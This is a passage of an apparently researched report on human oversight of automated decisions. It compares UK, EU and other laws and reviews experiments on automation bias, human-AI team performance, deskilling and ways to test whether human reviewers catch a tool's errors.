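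The UK kept the GDPR, including its general prohibition, when it left the EU. From 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that prohibition with permission subject to safeguards. A British employer may now let its tool reject 950 people without showing that this is necessary for a contract or that they consented. The employer still needs a lawful basis for using their data, such as a legitimate interest that the applicants' interests do not outweigh.

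In return, the employer must tell applicants about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The EU attaches much the same safeguards to its contract and consent exceptions. The UK also still bans solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, with exceptions. For most applicants, a UK employer must therefore respond to objections after the decision but, unlike an EU employer, does not have to justify making it without a recruiter.

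British legislators also defined a solely automated decision in the statute, whereas the EU had left the definition to guidelines and judges. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, the organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can also specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which cases involve a person meaningfully and which do not. The *Data Protection Act 2018* gives them this power for police and other law enforcement bodies, and they have a matching power for everyone else. They could use these powers to rule out token reviews, or to declare a light check sufficient for a whole class of decisions.

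The draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains how the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interprets the new rules. The ICO published it on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. It intends to use the guidance in preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The guidance was still a draft in June, so employers should check whether a final version has replaced it.

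According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, the draft requires active rather than token involvement. The reviewer should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because the designers finish before there is a case to decide. A firm therefore can't avoid the safeguards on the grounds that its managers chose the scoring criteria. Having a "human in command" of the system, as this kind of oversight is called, is not enough on its own to make the individual decisions human ones.

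The ICO's examples show where it is hard to tell whether the rules apply. A payment system that accepts some types of card and declines others only applies a rule that a person has already set, so the ICO does not treat the outcome as a decision. By the same reasoning, an online form that turns away anyone without a nursing licence might fall outside the rules, though the effect on the applicant is the same as a rejection by the ranking tool. In another example, a bank's software freezes an account, which may inconvenience someone with savings elsewhere but seriously harm someone whose rent is due. The ICO encourages organisations that can't reliably tell these groups apart to offer the safeguards to everyone.

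The regulator published a report on recruitment at the same time, based on voluntary engagement with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many of them described their tools as supporting decisions, but the ICO found that the tools were often making decisions with significant effects on candidates, without meaningful human involvement. These employers may therefore have owed candidates safeguards without knowing it. Because the employers volunteered, they are not a representative sample. A firm that knew its human review was a sham would have had little reason to take part, so the problem may be worse among employers in general.

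The ICO also wants employers to tell candidates when they use automation, how accurate the tool is and how to challenge the result. It accepts that too much detail could help candidates game the system. For example, a candidate who knows that the tool marks down career gaps could explain hers, but she could also hide it by stretching the dates of her previous job.

### Rules in other countries

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases the required human involvement on how serious a decision's effects could be. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire to determine which of four impact levels applies. Effects are brief and easy to reverse at the lowest level and permanent at the highest. Software may make decisions by itself at the two lower levels, but at the two higher levels people must intervene at specified points and a human must make the final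 decision.

Since January 2025, California law has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change treatment on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. A licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that judgement. Insurers may still approve treatment automatically. This asymmetry is sensible for patients, because quick approval rarely harms them.

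The state's privacy regulator has also defined human involvement for other significant decisions, including hiring, in rules that businesses must follow from January 2027. The person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is close to the British approach, but a recruiter can more easily tell whether she meets it, since reading only the score would not count as analysing it with other information.

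Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law on automated decision-making. The new law, due to apply from January 2027, does not require a person to take part before a decision is made. Its duties apply when a system materially influences an important decision, so a company cannot avoid them by having an employee sign the result.

In South Korea, the AI Basic Act has required human supervision of "high-impact" AI, including AI for hiring and lending, since January 2026. The Act gives affected people no right to a review, but they can use the country's data protection law to refuse certain fully automated decisions or ask for an explanation. US federal agencies have followed M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office that combines oversight during use with appeals afterwards. The memorandum binds agencies but gives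 individuals no right they can enforce in court.

| Rule | Trigger | Human role before the decision takes effect | Remedy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Required unless an exception applies | Human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Restricting, suspending or closing a worker's account | A human takes the decision | Review on request, with a written reply within two weeks |
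| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | None, except for some decisions using sensitive data | Information, representations, human intervention and a chance to contest |
| Colorado's 2026 law | System materially influences an important decision, such as on a job or loan | None | After an adverse result, correction of wrong data and human review, as far as commercially reasonable |
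| California's law on health insurers | Denying, delaying or changing care as medically unnecessary | A licensed health professional decides | Existing complaints procedures and independent medical review |
| Canada's directive | Federal administrative decision that a system makes or supports | None at levels I and II; a human takes the final decision at levels III and IV | Whatever means of challenge the department's decisions normally carry |
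| South Korea's AI Basic Act | High-impact AI, such as for hiring or lending | Human supervision of the system, but not of each decision | None in the Act; refusal or explanation under data protection law |
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Oversight suited to the risk, by trained staff | Timely human review and appeal, where appropriate |

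Article 22 and the British rules apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. If a recruiter spends two minutes on each application and a court accepts this as meaningful involvement, a rejected applicant has no right under these rules to have anyone reconsider. In Colorado, she can still ask for a review because the tool influenced the result. Colorado's trigger is better, because someone whom a hurried recruiter rejected on a tool's advice needs a second look about as much as someone whom the tool rejected alone. However, companies can use the phrase "commercially reasonable" to avoid some reviews.

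### Before the decision, or after a complaint?

The strongest reason to require a human decision beforehand is that some harm is hard to undo. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses an urgent operation may not survive the appeal. A driver who gets his account back after three months has still lost the income from that time. Prior review also protects people who would never complain, because the reviewer looks at every case.

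Such a review is expensive, though, and the reviewer sees only what is already in the file. If a nurse's application shows an unexplained five-year gap, a conscientious recruiter may still not know that she was caring for her father. The nurse can explain this when she asks for a review, so a review that she starts can correct mistakes that even a careful reader of the file could not detect.

Reviewing on request also leaves more time for each case. Instead of spending 33 hours on two-minute checks, the recruiter could let the tool reject 950 people and review only those who ask. If 48 people asked, about one in twenty, she could spend 20 minutes on each and finish in 16 hours.

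People who don't ask for a review don't get one. Suppose the tool has wrongly rejected 24 people who took time off to care for relatives. If they are as likely to object as everyone else, about one of them will. The recruiter may correct that case and invite the applicant to an interview, but the other 23 will hear nothing. None of the rules in the table clearly requires the recruiter to look for similar cases, though data protection and discrimination law would give the employer good reason to. Review on request resembles Robodebt in relying on people to object.

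A later review may also come too late, for example after the firm has filled the post, and the reviewer may be reluctant to overrule her own employer's decision. Companies can reduce the first problem by delaying the effect of a decision until the time for objecting has passed. An employer could hold the post open for a week, and a platform could let a driver keep working in the meantime unless he seems dangerous. Companies can reduce the second problem by giving the review to someone who had no part in the original decision.

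Under British law enforcement rules, police may withhold the usual safeguards for an automated decision when telling the suspect about it would damage an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect cannot object to a decision she doesn't know about, so somebody must review it without her asking. The same reasoning applies to other people who are unlikely to object, such as a patient in a coma or a child whose parents don't speak the language.

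Canada's scale seems a better guide than a single rule for every decision. A human should decide first where a mistake would be grave or irreversible, or where the person could not realistically object. Where a mistake is easy to correct and the person can easily object, review on request is enough. Rejection for a single job falls between the two. A reasonable employer might have a recruiter read the borderline applications before sending any rejections and offer everyone else a review. The scale's weakness is that the organisation usually chooses the level, and it saves money by choosing a low one.

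### Who asks for a review?

Few people appeal, judging by the best figures, which come from American health insurance. KFF, a health research organisation, found that people with plans bought through the federal marketplace appealed against fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. Insurers reversed 44% of the denials that were appealed. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public scheme for older people, patients and doctors appealed against about 12% of refusals to approve treatment in advance that year. Insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80% of those they appealed.

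People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so these figures do not show that four in five refusals were wrong. Software also did not make all the refusals. But with so few appeals, even a modest error rate among the refusals nobody appealed would leave many more mistakes uncorrected than corrected. The gap between the two schemes may partly reflect the fact that a refusal in advance means going without treatment, while a denied claim often concerns a bill for treatment the patient has already had. Doctors, who know the procedure, can also appeal on a patient's behalf.

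A rejected job applicant has no professional to argue for her, and applying elsewhere usually takes less effort than contesting the result. She may not know that software rejected her, or why. In February 2025, in an Austrian case about a woman refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract, the CJEU held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. But a job applicant also has to request that explanation.

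The people behind the leading cases were unusually persistent or well supported. OQ pursued a complaint through a regulator and a German court to Luxembourg, and the Uber drivers had an organisation that could pay lawyers and compare their experiences. Unions and consumer groups can help people who would not act alone, and the GDPR allows certain non-profit bodies to complain on their behalf. Employers can put a review link in the rejection letter, with a box for explaining anything the tool may have misread. They should also record how many applicants use the link and who they are. If none of the 950 applicants asks for a review, the firm shouldn't assume they were satisfied, because they may not have known there was anything to contest.

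## Do human overseers catch errors and bias?

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, that tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating. The researchers asked 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The professionals followed the recommendations of a discriminatory system as often as those of a fair one.

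The applicants were real people, but the jobs were not real. A few months earlier, 528 members of the public had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and had played a game in which each received a loan that tripled in value and then decided how much to pay back. The researchers trained software on the results to predict who would do well. Their "generic" version used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

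Each professional saw 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair system's grades, and a third saw the generic system's. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done. The researchers also told people with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite this warning, they relied on it as much as the others relied on the fair system. In a conference summary, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed each system in 55% of cases. That is low, since someone tossing a coin between two applicants would agree with the software half the time. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either system. The researchers conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This should not reassure applicants much, because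 the professionals rejected 45% of the advice from both systems and so did not distinguish the fair one from the unfair one.

The grades still changed who was chosen. The professionals favoured women when they decided alone. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one. The professionals also favoured Germans on their own, but the fair system did not reduce that bias, and the generic system led to discrimination against Italians. The fair system may have done less to change the nationality bias because the professionals had earlier rated nationality as more important than gender.

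Thirteen of the participants then took part in interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They thought they could judge an applicant's "soft" qualities better than software could. They also wanted guidance on when to override the software, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Thirteen volunteers can't be taken to represent 1,411 people, but their answers suggest that giving recruiters authority to overrule a tool may not help applicants if recruiters think their job is to apply the firm's preferences.

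*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that, with the reservation that anyone paid by results could expect to earn more by following the discriminatory system. In the researchers' checks, this generic hiring model was right about 91% of the time and the fair one about 85%. Employers can create the same incentive, but the experiment doesn't show what the professionals would have done without it.

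### Choosing from five résumés

In a hiring experiment in the United States, participants followed biased advice much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed the choices of 528 people recruited online. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The researchers used ratings of the work histories from forty other people to make these four about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. Each valid answer therefore contained either two white men and one of the other men, or one white man and two of the others.

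The researchers simulated the AI, which let them set its bias. They set the moderate level to the average preference they found when they ran résumés through three real language models. They also reversed the bias to see whether people would follow it when it went against the usual American stereotypes. These are the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager.

| Advice shown to participants | Share of recommendations that went to white candidates | Estimated chance that a participant picked more white candidates |
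|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Always for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Always for the other group | 0% | 9% |

Without advice, people treated the groups alike. With moderately biased advice, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the software's. They resisted only the most extreme bias, and then only in about one case in ten, or about one in seven for low-paid jobs.

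A low opinion of the software gave participants limited protection against its bias. When the advice for well-paid jobs always went against white candidates, participants who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than they were without advice. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Some participants first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status, of the kind employers use in bias training. This seemed to raise their selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by up to 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

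The four serious candidates were equally good, so no single choice was a mistake, and it was reasonable for a participant to let the software break a tie. The discrimination existed only in the pattern across many choices, and each participant saw just two scenarios with biased advice. A recruiter overseeing such software has the same difficulty. But the software never recommended the unsuitable candidate, so the experiment did not test whether people would reject obviously bad advice.

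Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* draws the broad conclusion that rules calling for a human in the loop fall short of addressing this problem. The researchers' result supports this for bias that is invisible in a single case, but it is weaker evidence about trained staff with more time.

Differences between the two tasks could explain why this result differs from the European one. The European professionals had written down their own preferences before they saw any advice, and their applicants differed visibly in education and income. The Americans had four minutes to consider four near-identical candidates, and they received no warning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people have to account for their decisions. There is therefore no single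 figure for how often overseers defer to machines.

### Knee scans and bail hearings

Medical images allow a cleaner test because there is usually a right answer. In a 2023 randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues, 40 clinicians looked for ruptures of a knee ligament on MRI scans. Each clinician read scans both with and without AI help, in a randomly assigned order, so the researchers could compare the same person's performance under both conditions. Bauer reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI help.

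This figure is a share of the errors, not of all diagnoses. Suppose a clinician makes 20 mistakes in 200 scans when working alone and 11 with the software's help, and that five of the 11 happen because she believed the software when it was wrong. Automation bias then explains about 45% of her remaining errors, even though she makes far fewer than before. The figure is evidence that clinicians fail to catch many of the software's mistakes, but not that they would do better without the software.

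All three experiments tested whether people accept bad advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another form of automation bias in aviation and monitoring work, where people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. A recruiter who reads only the top 50 applications makes this kind of mistake with the rest.

Evidence from real workplaces is rarer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. The judges evidently did not come to depend on the tool. Whether defendants gained depends on whether the judges or the tool were right when they disagreed, and the drift alone is not enough to determine that. The same work describes an experiment in which a score did not make people's decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened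 the racial disparity in them.

### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well they performed together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, roughly as when a recruiter uses a ranking tool.

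The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted every result into Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain. But they did worse by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

People who use a tool can make better decisions than they would alone and still do worse than the tool would by itself. Suppose the recruiter's tool judges 900 of 1,000 applicants correctly, and she would judge 800 correctly without it. When she reviews its output, she corrects 60 of its 100 mistakes but also overturns 90 of its correct judgements. Together they get 870 right, which is 70 more than she would alone but 30 fewer than the tool would without her review.

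The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People scored 81% at identifying birds, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. The researchers hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

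Human overseers seem to help most where they are better than the AI system, which is a problem for oversight policy because an organisation has the least reason to buy the system in those cases.

These experiments mostly predate today's language models. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments measured the AI by itself.

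One notable difference from the 2024 results was that people gained more from AI that explained its output. In 2024, explanations had made no significant difference. Combinations in which people and AI did separate parts of a task also did better in the new analysis. The researchers treat both findings as leads for future experiments, since tasks with explanations may also differ from the others in other ways.

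*AutoAnalysis* calls for some caution because it is a preprint, and AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, while researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. It also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to review and publish, so many of the systems it covers are probably older than those firms use now.

Neither analysis measured oversight itself. An average score counts every mistake equally, while the law treats some mistakes as more serious than others. If the 60 mistakes the recruiter corrects are unlawful rejections of carers, and the 90 she introduces are harmless swaps between similar candidates, 870 correct decisions may be better than 900. To measure oversight, researchers would have to record which errors people catch, but most have only counted correct answers.

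### Does using AI wear away the skill to check it?

Overseers may also become less competent over time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, argues that people stay competent to oversee a system by practising the work, which the system now does for them. A lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years may become worse at judging what a good contract leaves out. This is plausible, but the direct evidence comes almost entirely from one medical procedure.

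In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using such software, looking only at procedures the doctors did without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

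According to The Hospitalist, the researchers said that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that detection rates fell more in centres where they had started higher. The researchers took this as a sign that even skilled people are affected. The larger fall may also have occurred because unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average anyway.

Nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random, so the fall could also be due to the season or a different mix of patients having the unassisted procedure. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, urged caution about blaming the fall on AI alone.

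Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
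|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. The other changes were not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same.

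Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore fade once people stop using the software. The trial was also small, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 procedures in the last phase, so it could have missed a modest decline.

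If that explanation is right, a recruiter who supervises a ranking tool every week faces the same risk as the Polish doctors. But both studies measured how well people work without the software, and neither tested whether they notice its errors while it is running, which is the recruiter's job. The link between the two abilities is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

### Green's case against oversight policies

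Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight policies are a loophole for flawed algorithms. He reviewed 41 policies and found that they relied on people to judge an algorithm's output reliably and correct its errors, which the evidence suggests people cannot do.

Green argues that ineffective oversight policies also do harm, because they make it easier to adopt algorithms that the public would otherwise reject. An agency with a biased risk score can answer its critics by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

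*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) says that Article 14 works only if people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that people have performed poorly at this task. It also notes that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved. Together these points support Green's worry, because a safeguard that reassures people without catching mistakes leaves them worse informed than having no safeguard.

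Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm before using it. An agency would first show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and give empirical evidence that the human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a public hospital that buys a ranking tool to describe its oversight measures. Under Green's scheme, the hospital would instead have to show, perhaps by testing the tool with recruiters, that recruiters notice when the tool has wrongly marked down carers. If they didn't, the hospital could not count the recruiters' presence in the tool's favour.

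The strength of this evidence depends partly on whether laboratory results carry over to the workplace. Participants recruited online have no training in the system, no colleagues to ask and no career at stake. Professionals who must defend their decisions may check more carefully, or they may check less because they have a queue of cases and a manager who dislikes delays. The Joint Research Centre tested professionals, who still did not distinguish a fair system from an unfair one. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate the problem in some workplaces and understate it in others, and an agency can only find out by testing its own staff.

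People can oversee algorithms well in some cases. People who were better than the AI at identifying birds corrected it well, and human review might have prevented some of the false fraud accusations in Michigan. The evidence supports the narrower claim that people oversee poorly when the system is better than they are at the task, or when its mistakes can't be seen by looking at a single case. Many of the systems that agencies want to buy meet at least one of these conditions.

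Removing human overseers also has drawbacks. When the Australian government did so in Robodebt, people lost the official who would have asked for their payslips. An overseer who catches few errors may still hear someone's explanation or notice that complaints have suddenly doubled. Green's proposal does not require agencies to remove anybody, but a legislator who remembers only his criticism of human oversight might decide that reviewers are a waste of money.

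His scheme also has problems. He wrote about governments, and private employers have no voters to approve their software. An agency would also be justifying a tool it already wants. And the people who would decide without the tool are often flawed too. The Joint Research Centre's professionals favoured women and Germans even without software. A justification that examined only the tool would miss this, so an agency should have to compare the tool with how its staff decide now.

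Even so, Green is right that the burden of proof should lie with the agency. An agency that relies on overseers to make a doubtful system safe is claiming that they can do so, and it can test that claim before the system affects anyone.

### Little evidence on AI agents

In nearly all these experiments, software produces one output, such as a score or a diagnosis, and a person accepts or rejects it. Designs for oversight are built around the same setup. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that every model of oversight it compares was meant for a human receiving the output of a classifier, a system that sorts cases into categories.

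Overseers of AI agents have to choose what to check, which participants in the hiring and medical experiments never had to do because the researchers put each case in front of them. Suppose an agent that is filling a post confuses two applicants with the same name in its sixth step, and every later step follows correctly from that mistake. The recruiter sees a tidy list of interviews at the end. To catch the error, she would have to decide which of perhaps 40 steps to open and when to interrupt.

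*AutoAnalysis* covers generative AI, but it pools results on how well people and AI perform a task together, not on whether a supervisor notices when an agent goes wrong. Whether the supervisor's attention also declines as approval requests accumulate is a separate question.

The experiments have two other gaps, which matter for both agents and simpler tools. First, most are short, while a recruiter may use the same tool for years and check it less as she comes to trust it. Second, mistakes have to be fairly common for a short experiment to produce results. In the résumé experiment, half the scenarios each participant saw contained biased advice. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in 2,000 tasks, its overseer may not encounter one for months, and none of these experiments shows whether she would still be looking for mistakes by then.

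## How can oversight be designed and tested so that it works?

Overseers can fail because they can't see a mistake, can't act on it, or have a reason to let it pass, and fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does or the effects of what it does. She needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. She needs the self-control to decide what to do and then do it, which includes staying attentive. She also needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while taking other people's interests into account.

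How much of each the overseer needs depends on the system. Someone who works beside a factory robot may need a stop button. Someone who oversees a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its output and report problems to the provider.

### How workplaces defeat the four conditions

Managers can remove an overseer's causal power without changing the software. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues call an option that makes no real difference a "pseudo-option". They still count an option as real if it is merely unattractive, such as pressing a stop button that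 halts a whole production line.

Overseers lack epistemic access when they don't have the time or training to judge an output. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, sometimes suggested chemotherapy that did not suit the patient. According to the EDPS, its providers relied on doctors to catch such errors, but many doctors had neither the time nor enough understanding of the system to challenge it. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers received scores for the risk of severe partner violence, often without enough training to interpret them.

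Self-control, in this sense, depends on working conditions as well as character. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Content moderators have the opposite problem. The EDPS describes subcontractors that expect them to judge posts, including scenes of violence and child abuse, within seconds and often without mental health support.

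Overseers are less likely to have fitting intentions when their employer rewards something else. The EDPS says that many of the staff who still handled Robodebt notices processed them without proper review, partly because they had volume targets. A recruiter can face a milder conflict if she must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. If the tool has wrongly given carers low scores, correcting this means inviting people who look less suitable on her screen. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, would probably have left the scores unchanged.

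On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for a result, so a firm that withholds any of them cannot fairly blame its overseer when something goes wrong. But an inspector cannot tell from these conditions how much of each is enough. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave terms such as "sufficient" open because contexts differ. The firm therefore still has to measure what its overseer achieves.

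### A test with 1,000 applications

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is a mistake by the system. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well an overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error when they see some evidence of one. Two recruiters with equal sensitivity may still behave very differently because one is quicker to object.

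Suppose a firm tests its recruiter on 1,000 applications for which it already knows the right answer, either invite or reject. The tool is wrong on 50 of them. The recruiter overrides the tool 30 times when it is wrong and 95 times when it is right. Her hit rate, the share of wrong outputs that she overrides, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Her false alarm rate, the share of right outputs that she overrides, is 95 out of 950, or 10%.

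Even with these seemingly good rates, the recruiter more than doubled the number of mistakes. She missed 20 of the tool's errors and introduced 95 new ones, so 115 applicants get the wrong answer instead of 50. The tool is right so often that even a low false alarm rate produces many wrong overrides.

Whether her review is still worthwhile depends on what each kind of mistake costs. She removed 30 errors at the price of 95 new ones, so it pays only if a missed error costs more than 95/30, or about 3.2, times as much as a wrong override. The general formula for this break-even ratio is:

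(false alarm rate ÷ hit rate) × (number of right outputs ÷ number of wrong outputs)

Here that is (0.10 ÷ 0.60) × (950 ÷ 50). The review could pass this test if the errors she catches are unlawful rejections of carers and her wrong overrides mostly give weak candidates an unnecessary interview. It probably fails if many of her wrong overrides turn away good applicants. The formula also leaves out her 33 hours of work.

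The same recruiter's review would be much more useful with a worse tool. If the tool were wrong on 200 of the 1,000 applications and her rates stayed the same, she would catch 120 errors and introduce 80, reducing total errors from 200 to 160. As a firm improves its tool, it therefore needs a better overseer to justify reviewing every output.

The firm might tell the recruiter to be more careful, or less fussy. If her sensitivity stays the same, the standard form of the theory predicts roughly these results.

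| Readiness to override | Errors caught, out of 50 | Right outputs overridden, out of 950 | Mistakes after review | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 19 | 54 | 1.3 |
| As in the test | 30 | 95 | 115 | 3.2 |
| High | 38 | 190 | 202 | 5.0 |

If a manager urges her to be more vigilant, she may only move to a lower row of the table, where she catches eight more errors but introduces another 95. To catch more errors without more wrong overrides, she needs greater sensitivity, which might come from better information, more time or practice.

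Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three increasingly demanding kinds of effective oversight. A person may take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or achieve synergy, where the person and system together do better than either alone. The recruiter detects most of the errors but does not achieve synergy, because the tool alone makes fewer mistakes than the two do together.

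### Why counting overrides proves nothing

An auditor who knew only that the recruiter had overridden 125 outputs could not tell whether she was good at spotting the tool's errors. Someone who reversed the tool's decision on 125 randomly chosen applications would have the same number of overrides, but would on average correct about six errors and introduce about 119.

High agreement is just as ambiguous. The EDPS cites an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. As with the police in Durham, we cannot tell from that figure alone whether this reflects automation bias or sensible trust. A minimum number of overrides would make matters worse, because staff could meet it by reversing borderline decisions. Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs may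 override outputs just to feel needed.

To calculate the two rates, the firm needs to know the right answers, which are hard to get in hiring because nobody finds out how rejected applicants would have done in the job. Judging fairness is even harder. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once, so a tester has to choose one before counting errors. Invented applications avoid part of the problem. If adding a career gap to a strong application sharply lowers its score, the firm can count the low score as an error. But a recruiter who notices unfairness to people with career gaps might still miss unfairness to people with foreign names.

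The test also has to contain enough errors. With 50 errors, a measured hit rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 72%. With ten errors, the range is about 31% to 83%, so the firm could hardly tell a poor overseer from a good one. Using 50 wrong outputs and only 100 right ones would shorten the test from 33 hours to five, at two minutes per output. However, a recruiter who finds errors in a third of applications will probably be more alert than she is on an ordinary day.

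### Do warnings help?

A warning is the cheapest measure, and the AI Act's provision on awareness of automation bias encourages it. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested warnings on 93 people in Austria, 90% of them full-time students. Each participant used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for one job, then did the same for another. The researchers planted three errors for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose degree it did not recognise. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

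A control group received basic instructions. A second group was also warned that similar systems had made errors and told to check the information. A third group learned that data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

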